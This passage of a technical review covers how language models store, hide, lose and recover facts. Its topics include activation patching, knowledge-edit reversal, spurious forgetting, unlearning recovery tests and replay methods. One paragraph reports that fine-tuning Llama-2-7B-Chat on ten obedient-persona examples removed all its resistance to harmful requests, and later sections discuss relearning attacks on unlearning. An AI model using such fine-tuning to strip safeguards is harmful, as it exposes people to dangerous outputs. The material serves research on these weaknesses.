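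A second control, which compared patching different tokens, is more convincing. In about 500 runs where Qwen-2.5-7B had memorised the facts but never learned to use them, patching the entity scored 0.64, while patching a random token scored 0.14. The search over layers was presumably the same in both cases, so it can't explain most of the difference. The useful state also doesn't depend on the wording of the chained question. Taking the state from the simple training question instead gave a similar map of successful layer pairs, with a correlation of 0.80.

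These controls support the claim that the entity's state contains something useful, but they don't explain why moving it helps. When a late state is patched into a middle layer, the layers in between process it a second time, so the model gets extra computation as well as a relocated fact. A chained question needs two lookups, and a model that finishes the first one late may have too few layers left for the second, even if neither fact is new. Running the same scan on old facts would show whether the problem is specific to new ones.

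The written-reasoning results also suggest that the order of computation matters. When told to write out two steps, Qwen-2.5-7B answered 39.0% of the chained questions correctly. This achieved more than half of the improvement from the best patch, without anyone needing to know the answer beforehand. On intersection questions, however, accuracy fell from 77.4% to 39.8%. Part of that fall may come from the marking, which counted any reply without the label "Answer:" as wrong.

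### Training the middle layers to match the late ones

Dai and colleagues turned their diagnosis into a training method that needs no patch and no answer at test time. *Layer-wise representation self-distillation* adds a second penalty to the ordinary loss:

total loss = answer loss + λ × average of ‖h_middle − h_late‖² / ‖h_late‖²

Here h_middle and h_late are the hidden states at the entity's tokens, halfway and three-quarters of the way through the model, and λ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty treats the late state as fixed, so training pulls the middle state towards it. The model still trains only on single facts.

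With λ = 1, accuracy on chained questions rose from 8.5% to 16.6% for Qwen2.5-1.5B and from 9.6% to 18.7% for Qwen2.5-3B. The gains were smaller for LLaMA-3.2-1B (8.9% to 10.6%) and LLaMA-3.2-3B (13.2% to 15.7%). Recall stayed at about 98%. The researchers chose the pair of layers in trials on Qwen2.5-3B, which may inflate that model's gain, but they used the same relative depths for the other three.

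The improvement is real but small, given how closely the training matched the two states. On chained questions, the relative distance between them fell from 0.34–0.71 to about 0.001, but the models still got more than 80% of these questions wrong. If the only problem had been that the facts were in the wrong layer, closing that distance should have helped more.

The trial runs on Qwen2.5-3B also complicate the explanation. Applying the penalty to the tokens just before the entity had no effect, as the theory predicts. Pulling layer 11 towards layer 18 raised accuracy from 10.2% to 15.3%, but pulling layer 18 towards layer 11 raised it to 15.9%. The second result could fit with the useful states found in early layers, or it could mean that making distant layers more alike helps for some other reason.

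### Prompts that bring back the old answer

Self-patching looks for a new fact that the model fails to use. After a knowledge edit, researchers may instead want to know why the old answer returns. Xie and colleagues call an edit *superficial* if added text can reverse it. They tried adding a Wikipedia summary of the old answer, a question that names it, or just the old answer repeated.

They report two measures. One is how often the model actually gives the old answer, and the other is how often the old answer is more probable than the new one. For the three editors below, the two never differed by more than four percentage points, so when the old answer overtook the new one it was usually also the model's reply. On Llama-3-8B, the old answer came back at these rates (%):

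| Editor | Wikipedia summary | Old answer repeated | Question naming the old answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| ROME | 55.0 | 61.7 | 38.4 |
| MEMIT | 52.8 | 40.2 | 37.2 |
| AlphaEdit | 72.5 | 68.2 | 34.5 |

The researchers selected their vulnerable test items using models edited with ROME, MEMIT and MEND. This selection should make ROME and MEMIT look worse than AlphaEdit, but AlphaEdit had the highest rates for two of the three kinds of text.

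To find the cause, Xie and colleagues patched states from the run with the added text into the run without it. Patching the early layers at the last token of the subject's name made the new answer less probable. Patching the later layers at the last token of the prompt made the old answer more probable than the new one. The added text therefore seems to weaken the new fact as the model processes the subject, and then bring in the old answer just before the model replies.

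To identify the attention heads behind the second effect, they translated each head's output directly into word probabilities, then set to zero the outputs of heads that gave the old answer a probability above 0.1. In Llama-3-8B edited with ROME, the old answer's average probability fell from 57.2% to 35.6%, while the new answer's rose from 16.5% to 20.7%. The same pattern appeared in all three models tested, with both ROME and MEMIT. However, the old answer remained more probable than the new one on average in all six cases, so these heads explain only part of the reversal.

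The researchers then broke each head's output into separate directions and removed those that contributed most to the old answer. Removing the top 10% in the same edited model lowered the old answer's probability from 61.4% to 48.6% and raised the new answer's from 16.1% to 22.7%.

Xie and colleagues conclude that these heads and directions encode the original knowledge. But all three kinds of added text name the old answer, and attention heads can copy words from the context. A head that copied "Joe Biden" from the prompt would pass the same tests even if the edit had completely erased the old fact. Adding text that names a third person would help distinguish copying from stored knowledge. If the same heads then promoted that person, they would be copying from the context. Removing heads chosen because they promote the old answer is also likely to make that answer less probable, whatever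 the heads' role, so the effect needs to be compared with that of removing other heads of similar influence.

### Controls for internal interventions

Changing a model's activations can alter its output for reasons unrelated to the information under test. The code may contain an error, or any disturbance of that size might have the same effect. He and Wu (2026) developed controls for these problems in *Does the Workspace Do the Work?*. The paper is about a theory of consciousness in which specialised processes share information through a common workspace, but the controls also apply to other internal interventions.

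They built a small language model whose modules communicate only by messages. One module knows who holds each object, and another knows where each person is. Suppose that Jeff has the football and is in the room, while Bill is in the hospital. To answer "Where is the football?", the first module can send "Jeff", and the second can look up Jeff's location. The researchers then insert a message from a different input, in which Bill has the football and is in the kitchen. Each possible use of the message predicts a different answer:

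- "Room", if the second module ignores it.
- "Kitchen", if the message contains the other input's final answer and the module just passes it on.
- "Hospital", if the message says "Bill" and the module looks Bill up in its own memory.

Over 2,048 cases in four trained models, the results were:

| Change | Result |
|---|---|
| Replace a message with itself | No output changed |
| Insert the other message at a step that nothing reads | No output changed |
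| Insert the other message where the second module reads it | 1,990 outputs gave the "hospital" type of answer, up from 9 |
| Also restore the second module's original lookup | The original output returned in 2,047 cases |
| Instead shift the lookup equally far in a random direction | The original output returned in 16 of the 2,015 cases that had changed |

The first two rows check the procedure, since any change there would reveal a fault in the code. The last two rows show that the inserted message works by changing what the second module looks up, and that a random change of equal size does not undo the message's effect.

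The self-patching maps contain rough versions of the first two controls. On the diagonal, each patch replaces a state with itself. Patching the entity in the last layers is close to patching a site that later computation doesn't use, because the model has already moved the information it needs to the final token. Patches there never helped. The unrelated-state control resembles equal-size noise, but it also adds information about another entity.

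An ordinary patch can't always show what the model does with the copied state. He and Wu trained two models that differed only in their training data. When they inserted a message that would lead to the same answer whether the model passed the answer on or looked it up, both models gave that answer in all 512 cases. When the test had three distinct predictions, one model passed on the other input's answer every time, and the second always looked the answer up. Distinct predictions could also strengthen self-patching. If a state from a question about a different tissue made the model name the drug for that tissue's gene, this would show that the state carried a specific fact and didn't just cause a general disturbance.

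Switching off a component can also hide its influence on the model's answers. In two models with a second route between the modules, setting the messages to zero reduced the number of correct answers by only 22 and 6 out of 512. Yet inserting another input's message changed 76 and 134 answers to the predicted one, compared with 3 and 2 for noise of equal size. By contrast, a model with another design answered all its questions correctly, but inserting a different message changed none of its 2,048 outputs, because one module could answer the questions alone.

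He and Wu also tried the method on an ordinary pretrained model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct. The model first named an object's owner and then looked up that person's locker code in a table. When the internal state at the name was replaced with one from a different input, the model gave the predicted code in 71 of 128 cases, up from 12. In 70 of the 72 cases where the output changed, restoring the model's original attention to the table brought back the original answer, and copying in only the altered attention reproduced the new one. Random attention changes of equal size passed both tests in 2 of the 72 cases. The owners and codes were in the prompt, so this experiment tested how the model uses information in its context, not how it uses facts stored in its weights.

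## Forgetting experiments: when answers change but stored facts survive

Training a model on new material can make it stop giving answers it used to give. Researchers usually call this forgetting, although the model may still store the old facts. To find out, they try to restore the old answers without supplying them again.

### A collapse within 150 training steps

Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning of Language Models*, use the term *spurious forgetting* for a loss of performance in which the underlying knowledge survives. In one of their first examples, on safety training, Llama-2-7B-Chat initially resisted every harmful request in a standard test. After the researchers trained it on ten examples that gave it an obedient persona, it resisted none. They then trained it to refuse ten harmful requests that were not in the original safety data, and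 it resisted about 99% of the test requests.

It is hard to know exactly which facts a commercial model learned, so Zheng and colleagues invented 200,000 people, each with six attributes such as a birthday, a university and an employer. They trained a model from scratch in three stages:

1. In pretraining, the model read biographies of 100,000 of these people.
2. In Task 0, it practised answering questions about people from the same group. This taught it the question format but no new facts.
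3. In Task 1, it learned to answer questions about 20,000 people it had never encountered.

Accuracy on the Task 0 questions fell from nearly 100% to about 10% in the first 150 steps of Task 1. By then the model had seen at most 7,200 of the 120,000 new questions.

For the recovery test, the researchers trained a copy of the model for one pass on half of the Task 0 questions and tested it on the other half. Recovered accuracy was close to 100% after the first 150 steps of Task 1 and 96% at the end, although by then the model scored only 11% without the extra training. The researchers had assigned the attributes at random, so the model could learn almost nothing about the answers in one half from those in the other.

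Zheng and colleagues also found that the first 150 steps of Task 1 changed the weights in nearly the same directions as Task 0 had, which they interpret as undoing what Task 0 taught. Later steps moved the weights in different directions, especially in the lowest layers and the input embeddings (the lists of numbers that represent each token).

This suggested freezing the embeddings and lowest layers during Task 1 as a remedy. With seven layers frozen and training stopped early, the model kept 44% accuracy on Task 0 and still learned Task 1 almost perfectly. The other methods that stored no old data reached at most 23% on Task 0 when Task 1 accuracy was above 99%, while replaying a fifth of the old data reached 77%. Freezing therefore helped, but the model still got more than half of the recoverable answers wrong.

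Freezing too many layers also makes new facts harder to learn. The researchers fine-tuned Llama-3-8B-Instruct on ten successive groups of ZsRE edits. Freezing the lowest layer after the first group raised efficacy from 62.5% to 70.9%, but freezing the lowest six layers throughout reduced it to 51.5%.

### Is "task alignment" a measurement?

Zheng and colleagues summarise their explanation as "task performance = task alignment + underlying knowledge", where *task alignment* is the model's ability to apply what it knows to a particular task. The distinction is useful, but the experiment does not measure the two terms separately.

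If recovered accuracy stands for knowledge, the formula puts alignment at about 0 before Task 1 (100 − 100) and about −90 after 150 steps (10 − 100). "Alignment" here is only the difference between two accuracy scores. Adding knowledge and alignment is also wrong, because performance requires both at once. Under addition, a model that knows every answer but can't express any of them would still get credit for its knowledge.

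The paper's definitions of knowledge don't solve this. In one passage, a fact counts as known only if the model can use it to answer a question, which would make knowledge the same as performance. In another, knowledge counts as retained if further training on unrelated facts can restore the original performance. Under the second definition, any successful recovery proves that knowledge survived, and any remaining loss counts as forgetting, even if a better recovery method might have undone it.

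An independent measure of alignment would have to predict which answers will return before anyone tries to restore them. Wang (2025) attempts something like this in *Real-Time Detection and Quantitative Analysis of Spurious Forgetting in Continual Learning*, scoring each token position in an answer from 0 to 1. A more specific explanation of what hides the facts would also help.

### Old facts that return without replay

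Palit, Draye and colleagues (2026), in *When Forgetting Is Not Catastrophic*, offer such an explanation for one kind of forgetting. They trained a small model on two groups of 2,000 invented people, A and B. For each attribute, they randomly split the possible answers into two halves, using one half for group A and the other for group B. They then trained the model on 500 new people without replaying any old facts.

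When the new people's answers came from both halves, accuracy on both old groups declined slowly. When the new answers came only from group B's half, group B was mostly unaffected at first, but accuracy on group A went through three phases:

- *Collapse*: it fell quickly, well before the model had learned the new facts.
- *Recovery*: it partly returned as the model learned them.
- *Erosion*: it then declined slowly and did not return.

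At the lowest point, the model recalled only 12% of the group A facts. But for 86% of them, it still ranked the correct answer above every other answer in group A's half. Each half contained roughly 60 to 110 answers, so guessing would do this only 1–2% of the time. The model had kept nearly all the information that distinguished one person from another, but it now ranked answers from the wrong half higher.

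The size of the collapse depends on the architecture. The model above had only attention layers. In a version with MLP layers, which ordinary language models have, accuracy on group A fell to 53%, recovered to 93% and then declined to 75%.

### Why the old facts move together

To explain the three phases, Palit and colleagues built a much simpler network that stores facts as pairs of keys and values, much as ROME treats an MLP matrix as a lookup table. The key for fact i is

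kᵢ = √α μ + √(1 − α) eᵢ

Here μ is a direction that all keys share, eᵢ is a random direction specific to fact i, and α sets how much the keys have in common. In a language model, the shared part might come from wording such as "The hometown of … is". The network multiplies the key by a matrix W₁ to get a hidden state h, rescales h to a fixed length, and multiplies the result by a second matrix to score each possible answer.

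Suppose training now uses only n new facts. For each new fact b, let δ_b be the gradient of its loss, which points in the direction that would make the answer worse. The effect on an old fact a follows in four steps:

1. Training changes W₁ in proportion to −(1/n) Σ δ_b k_bᵀ, summed over the new facts.
2. The old fact's key k_a stays the same, so its hidden state changes at the rate −(1/n) Σ (k_b · k_a) δ_b.
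3. Random directions are nearly perpendicular when there are many dimensions. The overlap k_b · k_a is therefore close to α for every pair of facts.
4. The rate of change is then approximately −α δ̄, where δ̄ is the average of all the δ_b.

This last expression is the same for every old fact, so all the old hidden states move in the same direction, at a speed set by the shared part of the keys. In simulations, the approximation stayed within 16% of the actual change until the end of the collapse.

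The movement is large only if the new facts' errors point the same way. The model at first spreads its guesses for unfamiliar people over both halves, so when all the new answers lie in one half, every new fact pushes probability towards that half. When the new answers come from both halves, these pushes mostly cancel.

The collapse also happens before the model learns the new facts because the shared change is faster. Each new fact's own error affects its hidden state with a weight of 1/n, where n is the number of new facts, while the average error affects every state with a weight of α. In the simulations, n = 128 and α = 0.5, so the average error's weight is 64 times larger.

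A small example shows how a common shift can hide a fact. Suppose an old fact gives a score of 3 to its correct answer, 1 to a rival from the same half, and 0 to the new group of answers, treated here as a single option. The highest score wins:

| Situation | Correct answer | Rival | New group | Model's answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before new training | 3 | 1 | 0 | Correct |
| Common shift of 5 | 3 | 1 | 5 | New group |
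| Shift subtracted | 3 | 1 | 0 | Correct |
| Common shift and erosion | 0.5 | 1 | 5 | New group |
| Shift subtracted after erosion | 0.5 | 1 | 0 | Rival |

If the model converts these scores to probabilities in the usual way, the shift reduces the correct answer's probability from 84% to 12%. That answer is still about seven times as probable as its rival, so the fact is hidden. In the last two rows, training has also changed something specific to this fact, and subtracting the shift no longer restores the answer. The second and fourth rows give the same output, so a test of the model's answer alone can't distinguish them.

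### Why the shift reverses

The recovery depends on *normalisation*, the step that rescales each hidden state to a fixed length. As the common shift grows, it leaves less of that length for the part specific to each fact. At first this helps the model learn, because the specific parts of the new facts still favour wrong answers. Once they favour the right ones, the shift hinders learning, and further training reduces it.

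Palit and colleagues derive an equation for this. If s is the size of the shift and σ is the size of the specific part, then s grows when

σγ_shared − sγ_specific

is positive and shrinks when it is negative. The two γ terms measure how strongly the shared direction and the specific part favour the right new answer over the model's current prediction. Early in training, γ_shared falls to almost zero, because the shift can choose the right half but not the right answer within it. After that, s grows while γ_specific is negative and shrinks once it becomes positive.

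Removing any one ingredient from the simple network changes the pattern. If the keys share little, or the new answers come from both halves, the old facts fade only gradually. Without normalisation, the old facts collapse and never recover. Erosion happens because the small overlaps left out of step 3 also change each old fact separately, and training does not reverse those changes.

The researchers also tested the explanation in the small language models. For each attribute, they averaged the change in answer scores across the old facts, then subtracted this average from every fact's scores. In the model with MLP layers, this raised accuracy at its lowest point from 53% to 99%. Like the single mask that reversed many knowledge edits, this shared correction could not have supplied the individual answers.

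The common shift probably doesn't explain all spurious forgetting. In the experiment by Zheng and colleagues, the attributes of the old and new people came from the same pools. Palit and colleagues found only a slow decline under that condition, so the sudden collapse in the earlier study must have depended on something else, perhaps the separate stage in which the model learned to answer questions.

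### Removing one direction from each weight update

Palit and colleagues then looked for the same effect in OLMo 2 1B, an ordinary pretrained language model. They tracked 422 CounterFact facts, 87% of which the model initially answered correctly. They fine-tuned the model either on invented people with randomly assigned attributes or on real products and their manufacturers. No new answer began with the same token as an old one.

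In a pretrained model, the old facts appear in many different kinds of prompt, so there is no single average state to correct. The researchers changed the weights instead:

1. Subtract the original weights from the fine-tuned ones, to get the update to each of 112 matrices.
2. Find the rank-one matrix that accounts for the largest share of each update.
3. Subtract it, and test the model again.
4. As a control, subtract a random rank-one matrix of the same size instead.

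The part they removed typically made up only 15% of an update's squared size. Accuracy changed as follows (%):

| New material | Training steps | Old facts: trained | Old facts: main direction removed | Old facts: random direction removed | New facts: trained | New facts: main direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented people | 80 | 28 | 77 | 28 | 3 | 1 |
| Invented people | 400 | 38 | 70 | 38 | 90 | 40 |
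| Real products | 80 | 73 | 88 | 73 | 46 | 25 |
| Real products | 400 | 55 | 79 | 55 | 100 | 66 |

After 80 training steps on facts about invented people, the model had lost most of its old answers but learned almost none of the new ones. Removing one direction from the update restored most of the lost answers. However, a random direction is a weak control, because removing it may have little effect on the model's behaviour. Removing another large part of the same update would be a harder test.

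The main direction also carried some of the new learning, so removing it might only return the model to an earlier stage of training. To check this, the researchers compared edited and unedited models with the same accuracy on new facts. When both knew 34% of the new product facts, the edited model recalled 88% of the old facts and the unedited model recalled 73%, so the edit did more than undo some of the training.

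Old answers partly returned on their own after training on invented people, but not after training on products. Palit and colleagues suggest that a product's type hints at its manufacturer, so the shared direction remains useful and training doesn't remove it. The two datasets differ in other ways, and the researchers tested only one pretrained model.

In both cases, accuracy on the old facts first rose from 87% to about 93%. Before the rise, the model already ranked these additional correct answers above alternatives of the same kind, but it ranked a continuation that wasn't an answer even higher. A rise in accuracy, like a fall, can come from a change in what the model tends to write.

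### How long hidden knowledge lasts

Hidden knowledge can still disappear if training continues. Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, trained a model on an artificial language in which each symbol had six interchangeable expansions. They then fine-tuned it on text that used only three of them. The model soon stopped producing the other three. But when one of those three appeared in the input, the model's internal state stayed almost the same as for an equivalent from the fine-tuning text, and this similarity lasted for orders of magnitude more training steps.

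Tripling the learning rate, which controls the size of each training step, made the output change about three times as fast and the internal structure degrade about nine times as fast. This fits an explanation in which a consistent push changes the output, while random fluctuations in the weight updates slowly damage the internal structure.

Luo and colleagues found a similar order of events in a model they trained on English and French and then only on English. The model stopped writing French long before step 100 of the English-only training, while its internal representations of French deteriorated later. It recovered French immediately if they reintroduced the language before that deterioration, but relearned it much less well if they did so afterwards. In larger code-writing models, they found the same separation only in some cases.

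The result of a recovery test therefore applies to only one point in a model's training. Old facts that are recoverable after 1,000 steps may not be after 100,000.

### What recovery proves

When training brings back an old answer, it may have restored access to a stored fact or taught the fact again. The risk of reteaching is greatest when the training includes the missing answer. *Probe-Geometry Alignment* (2026) edited a model to suppress a secret. Training on the secret brought it back in one to three steps, while training on background text without the secret did not restore it in 50. The paper takes a one-step return as proof that the edit had not removed the secret, and a probe supports this. The step count alone is weaker evidence, because a model that never held the secret might also learn it quickly.

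One solution is to compare learning speeds. *Lost but not erased* (2026) applies this to speech models that had first learned one language and then switched to another. When later trained on German, models that had started with German learned it faster than models that had started with English. The advantage disappeared when the researchers removed the earliest layers, which suggests that those layers had kept traces of German.

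A stronger solution is to retrain the model on some of the old facts and test it on others. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, developed this test for *machine unlearning*, which tries to remove chosen information from a trained model. They applied an unlearning method to a whole set of facts, then retrained the model on four-fifths of them and tested it on the rest. The facts had to be independent, so that learning some would not help the model guess the others.

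For facts that Llama 3 8B had learned in pretraining, such as the dates of historical events, accuracy on the fifth left out of retraining returned to at least 88% of the original model's. This held for all three unlearning methods in the main comparison. The original model received the same retraining, so a general improvement at answering the questions cannot explain the result.

Deeb and Roger also tested a model that had not previously been trained on the facts. They invented people with random birth years and retrained an ordinary Llama 3 on the birth years of four-fifths of them. Its accuracy on the remaining fifth was at most 31.2%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four options, so retraining on some of the facts taught the model almost nothing about the rest.

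However, this control used the invented birthdays, while the 88% figure comes from real facts that the model learned in pretraining. Nobody had an otherwise identical model that had never seen those facts. Some of the facts may also be partly guessable, which would raise the recovered score.

The 88% figure also includes answers that a model could get by guessing. Suppose the original model scores 65% on four-option questions and the unlearned model recovers to 57.2%, which is 88% of 65%. Subtracting the 25 points expected from guessing from both scores leaves 32.2 out of 40, a recovery of about 81%. A model that had lost all the tested knowledge would still be expected to score 25%, an apparent recovery of 38%.

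Failing to recover an answer does not prove that the model has lost it. Retraining on some facts helps recover others only if the same change hid them all, as the common shift does. In the simple network built by Palit and colleagues, replaying 16 of 128 old facts raised the lowest accuracy on the others from 17% to 50%, but did little to prevent erosion. If an unlearning method hid each fact in a different part of the model, retraining on one might not help recover the others.

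To check how well their test works, Deeb and Roger created a model that they knew contained hidden facts. They taught it the invented birthdays by training only the first half of its layers, then made it unlearn them by changing only the second half. Accuracy fell from 98% to 35%, but the information had to still be in the first half, which was unchanged. Retraining on other birthdays brought accuracy on the unlearned ones back to 83%. The test can therefore detect hidden facts, but it can also miss some.

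When the model had learned birthdays through ordinary fine-tuning, two of the three unlearning methods left less than 35% of the original accuracy recoverable. If the original model scored close to 100%, a model that never knew the birthdays would do about as well. Facts added by fine-tuning may be easier to remove than facts from pretraining, so experiments on recently taught facts can make an unlearning method look better than it is.

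Researchers still use this design. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) uses the same four-fifths split. *Rethinking Benign Relearning* (2026) tests which retraining data restore the missing answers, using data that exclude the target facts and comparing the results with a model trained without those facts from the start. On TOFU, a set of facts about fictitious authors, text with similar wording restored forgotten answers where text on the same topic did not. A recovery test can therefore fail to restore answers because it used the wrong retraining data.

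### Answers that no longer fit the expected format

Fine-tuning can also lower a factual score by changing how a model writes its answers. In *Knowing but Not Saying*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B on multiple-choice medical questions with explanations. Its exact-match score on TriviaQA, a general-knowledge test, then fell from 65.0% to 44.0%, but its accuracy on non-medical multiple-choice questions rose slightly, from 64.8% to 65.5%.

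Those two tests cover different facts, so the researchers also tested the same TriviaQA facts with both open questions and multiple choice. Exact match fell from 63.1% to 43.8%, while multiple-choice accuracy hardly changed. They call this a *factual access failure*, meaning the model can still recognise or rank the right answer but doesn't produce it when asked an open question.

Much of the loss came from changes in answer style. Chen and colleagues examined 300 questions that the original model had answered correctly and the fine-tuned model had not. In 77.3% of cases, the new answer was too long or in the wrong format. The medical training had taught the model to add explanations, and answers with explanations fail an exact-match test. A score that gives partial credit for matching words fell less, from 71.0% to 56.6%.

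With four example questions and answers in the prompt, the fine-tuned model correctly answered 90% of the 300 questions. The examples changed no weights, so they can't have taught the model the missing facts. But the researchers had selected questions that the original model got right and the fine-tuned model got wrong, and the fine-tuned model might have answered some of these correctly with any new prompt. Giving both models the same four examples on all the questions would show how much of the overall drop in accuracy was due to format.

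Chen and colleagues also tried to prevent the problem by penalising the model, during the medical training, for moving away from its original next-word probabilities on general text. They had removed passages that contained the test questions or answers, so this training could not simply reteach them. The TriviaQA score rose from 44.0% to 51.6%, about a third of the way back to the original. With Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the same method made almost no difference on TriviaQA (23.3% to 23.7%), even though ordinary fine-tuning had lowered that model's score by nearly ten points.

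## Replay and consolidation experiments, and what they are compared with

Developers who want to preserve a model's knowledge usually rely on replay, which means supplying old material again, though models sometimes recover old answers without it. Some researchers run replay in a separate "sleep" phase, often for *consolidation*, which means moving information from a temporary store, such as the context, into the weights or a condensed memory.

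Many of these studies report large gains over a model trained without replay. That comparison shows whether the whole procedure helps, but it doesn't isolate the effect of the replayed content.

### What a replay phase changes

Suppose a model has learned 500 facts and now has to learn 500 more. Adding the old facts to the new training data changes several things at once. The model sees the old facts again, it may train for more steps, and new facts make up a smaller share of each step, so the weights change differently from the start. Even irrelevant text might reduce forgetting by diluting the new facts, since old answers can collapse when many new facts push the model in the same direction.

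Three comparisons help separate these effects:

- **Equal steps.** The model without replay trains for the same number of steps. If replay fills half of each batch, the new facts appear half as often in those steps, so a second run should match the number of times the model sees them.
- **Unrelated text of equal length.** Ordinary text takes the place of the replayed examples. Any remaining benefit comes from dilution or extra training.
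- **Shuffled pairings.** The replayed questions and answers stay the same, but each question gets another question's answer. This preserves the format and vocabulary but removes the facts. Shuffled pairs also teach wrong answers, so the comparison with unrelated text is still necessary.

For example, suppose recall of old facts is 20% without replay, 35% with unrelated text and 80% with real replay. Then only 45 of the 60 points gained depend on what the model replayed.

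### Replaying the original facts

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *In-Cell Learning*, tested replay on compressed models that store each weight as one of 16 codes, multiplied by a scale shared with nearby weights. Their method changes each weight only within the range of values that round to its original code, so rounding the updated weights gives back the original file.

They taught a 1.7-billion-parameter model six sets of 500 synthetic facts, one set after another. In the replay run, half of the training material for each later set came from earlier sets. They also trained a model on all 3,000 facts at once:

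| Training | Facts recalled at the end (%) |
|---|---|
| One set at a time, no replay | 12.6 |
| One set at a time, with replay | 31.0 |
| All sets together | 61.2 |

Replay closed 38% of the gap between sequential and joint training. The paper describes replay as taking half of each set's training budget, which suggests that the sequential runs with and without replay had the same number of steps. Wikipedia text made up 10% of each pass in both runs, but no run replaced the old facts with an equal amount of unrelated text or shuffled them.

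The replayed content almost certainly mattered here because it included the tested facts, but the model may have relearned those facts instead of retaining them. By the paper's figures, each sentence from the first set appeared about 12 more times while the model learned the second set, and about 27 more times over the whole sequence. Recall of the second set even ended slightly higher than when the model first learned it. Replaying four-fifths of the old facts and testing the rest, as Deeb and Roger did in their recovery test, would show whether replay also preserves facts the model does not see again.

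Consolidation in this study means rounding the updated weights to new codes, which creates a new file with fresh room for changes. With two consolidations, average recall was 35.3% with replay and 14.6% without. These two runs had the same starting file, schedule and random seed, so the comparison confirms the benefit of replay. The evidence that consolidation helps is weaker. In the runs without consolidation, recall was 31.0% with replay and 12.6% without, but those runs started from a different 4-bit version of the model. Liu and colleagues found that the choice of version can itself strongly affect how well a model keeps learning.

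The general text used for replay also affects the results. When the researchers repeated the same passages in every pass, the model memorised them and became worse at predicting other text than it would have been with no replay. Drawing fresh passages solved this. When they changed only the source of the passages, recall of the new facts stayed at about 95%, but a model that replayed Wikipedia text did best on Wikipedia text and worst on passages from novels. Testing a model on text like its replay data can therefore make it look better preserved than it is.

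### Replaying the model's own output

The original training data is often unavailable. Marek, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Forgetting in Language Models*, instead had the model generate text before its new training, then used that text for replay. Their training objective is:

total loss = loss on new material + λ × replay loss

The number λ sets the strength of replay. The replay loss is either the ordinary next-token loss on the replayed text or a *KL penalty*, which measures how far the model's next-token probabilities have moved from those of the original model.

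In their largest experiment, they taught Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct to write Verilog, a language for describing computer hardware, and measured forgetting with three tests of science and general knowledge. For replay, they compared self-generated text with training data from another model, OLMo 3. Both almost eliminated forgetting when used with the KL penalty, but with the ordinary loss, the OLMo text caused more forgetting than no replay.

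This is close to the comparison with unrelated text, although OLMo's data probably resembles Llama's training data. Replay text does not have to come from the model if the original model's predictions are the training target. The same OLMo text produced opposite results, which is also evidence that dilution and extra training do not explain the benefit.

In this test, Marek and colleagues trained each model until its loss on held-out Verilog began to rise, rather than for a fixed number of steps. In several smaller experiments, they trained every model to the same loss on the new material. This is a useful alternative to matching steps, because a method can appear to prevent forgetting simply by learning less.

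Replay also has limits. A small model that had already trained on 17,000 tokens per parameter could not improve its Spanish without losing some English, even with the KL penalty, although a model trained on only 20 tokens per parameter could. Most of these experiments used models with 46 million parameters or fewer, so they don't show when a large commercial model would reach this limit.

### Replaying questions without their answers

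Zhang, He and colleagues (2026), in *Cortex*, move information from the context into the weights. One copy of the model receives the context and answers questions about it. A second copy, without the context, learns to match the first copy's output probabilities and internal states. Each update adds a small component to the MLP layers and freezes all earlier ones.

For replay, Cortex keeps the questions from earlier updates but not the contexts. Before each new update, the current model answers the old questions, and its answers become training targets. This tests preservation better than replaying the original facts, because it can only reinforce what the model has retained.

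The researchers made 50 sequential ZsRE edits to Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct and tracked the first 25 facts through the next 25 edits. With replay, accuracy on the original and rephrased questions stayed above 96%. Without it, accuracy fell to 40.5% for the version of Cortex that adds new units to each layer and to 8.0% for the version that adjusts existing matrices. Freezing the earlier components did not protect the answers, because later components changed the computation around the frozen ones.

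Both runs kept the new questions and 16 general examples per update, so the models without replay still trained on some unrelated material. However, nothing replaced the old questions when replay was removed, so the two runs did not get the same amount of training. Storing the old answers for replay instead of regenerating them changed the final result by less than one percentage point.

They also fine-tuned the model with LoRA on the same generated data. This comparison holds the examples constant and changes the form of the update. The main score is the *consolidation rate*:

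(score after the update − original score) / (score with the context − original score)

On a set of coding tasks, LoRA's rate was 23 points lower than that of the version that adds new units, even though both learned to match the same teacher's probabilities. The examples alone therefore don't explain Cortex's results.

After all 50 edits, that version had a consolidation rate of 88.9%. Its accuracy was 95.3% on direct questions but only 49.4% on questions that required inference. Accuracy on the inference questions had been 52.4% immediately after each edit, so most of the weakness came from how the model first learned the facts, not from later forgetting.

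### Dreaming as extra training data

In *Language Models Need Sleep*, Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues (2026) propose a sleep phase with two stages. The first moves information from parts of the model that change often to new weights in parts that change less often. In the second, called dreaming, the model writes synthetic training texts, and reinforcement learning rewards the ones that improve its performance.

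They tested whether models could answer questions about passages from SQuAD, a reading-comprehension dataset, without seeing the passages again. Accuracy (%) was:

| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Fine-tuning without dreaming | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Full sleep method | 48.9 | 46.2 |

Removing dreaming lowers scores by 10 to 13 points, but that means removing the synthetic texts, the training on them and the reinforcement learning all at once. SEAL, an earlier method that also trains on self-written texts, comes within 2 to 3 points of the full method, so most of the gain probably comes from what the two methods share. In synthetic-document experiments by Slocum and colleagues, training on varied restatements of a fact also helped models use it.

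The SQuAD results include none of the three matched comparisons. One useful control would be to train the model for the same number of steps on dreams about other passages. Another would be to keep the dreams but swap the facts in them.

Behrouz and colleagues also noticed that, after transferring information to the new weights, the model had access to it but had not learned to use it. They added a step that rewards the model for imitating an earlier version of itself. Removing this step lowered scores on three mathematics competitions by 1.1 to 2.4 points. This is evidence that the step helps with mathematics, but not a test of whether the model uses newly stored facts.

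### Recombining material from different domains

In *Discovery by Dreaming*, Zahn, Evans and Eagleman (2026) argue that consolidation is useful mainly because it combines knowledge from different domains. They fine-tuned models on paraphrases of earlier material, alternative replies and difficult edge cases.

When this material came from a single domain, there was no detectable effect. The largest drop was 1.8 points, with an uncertainty of 4.4 points. The single-domain and cross-domain runs used the same adapter size, judge model and test questions. With three runs of 150 questions each, the experiment could detect only effects of about five points or more, so a smaller benefit remains possible.

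The results across domains were mixed. The rank in this table sets the size of the trainable matrices:

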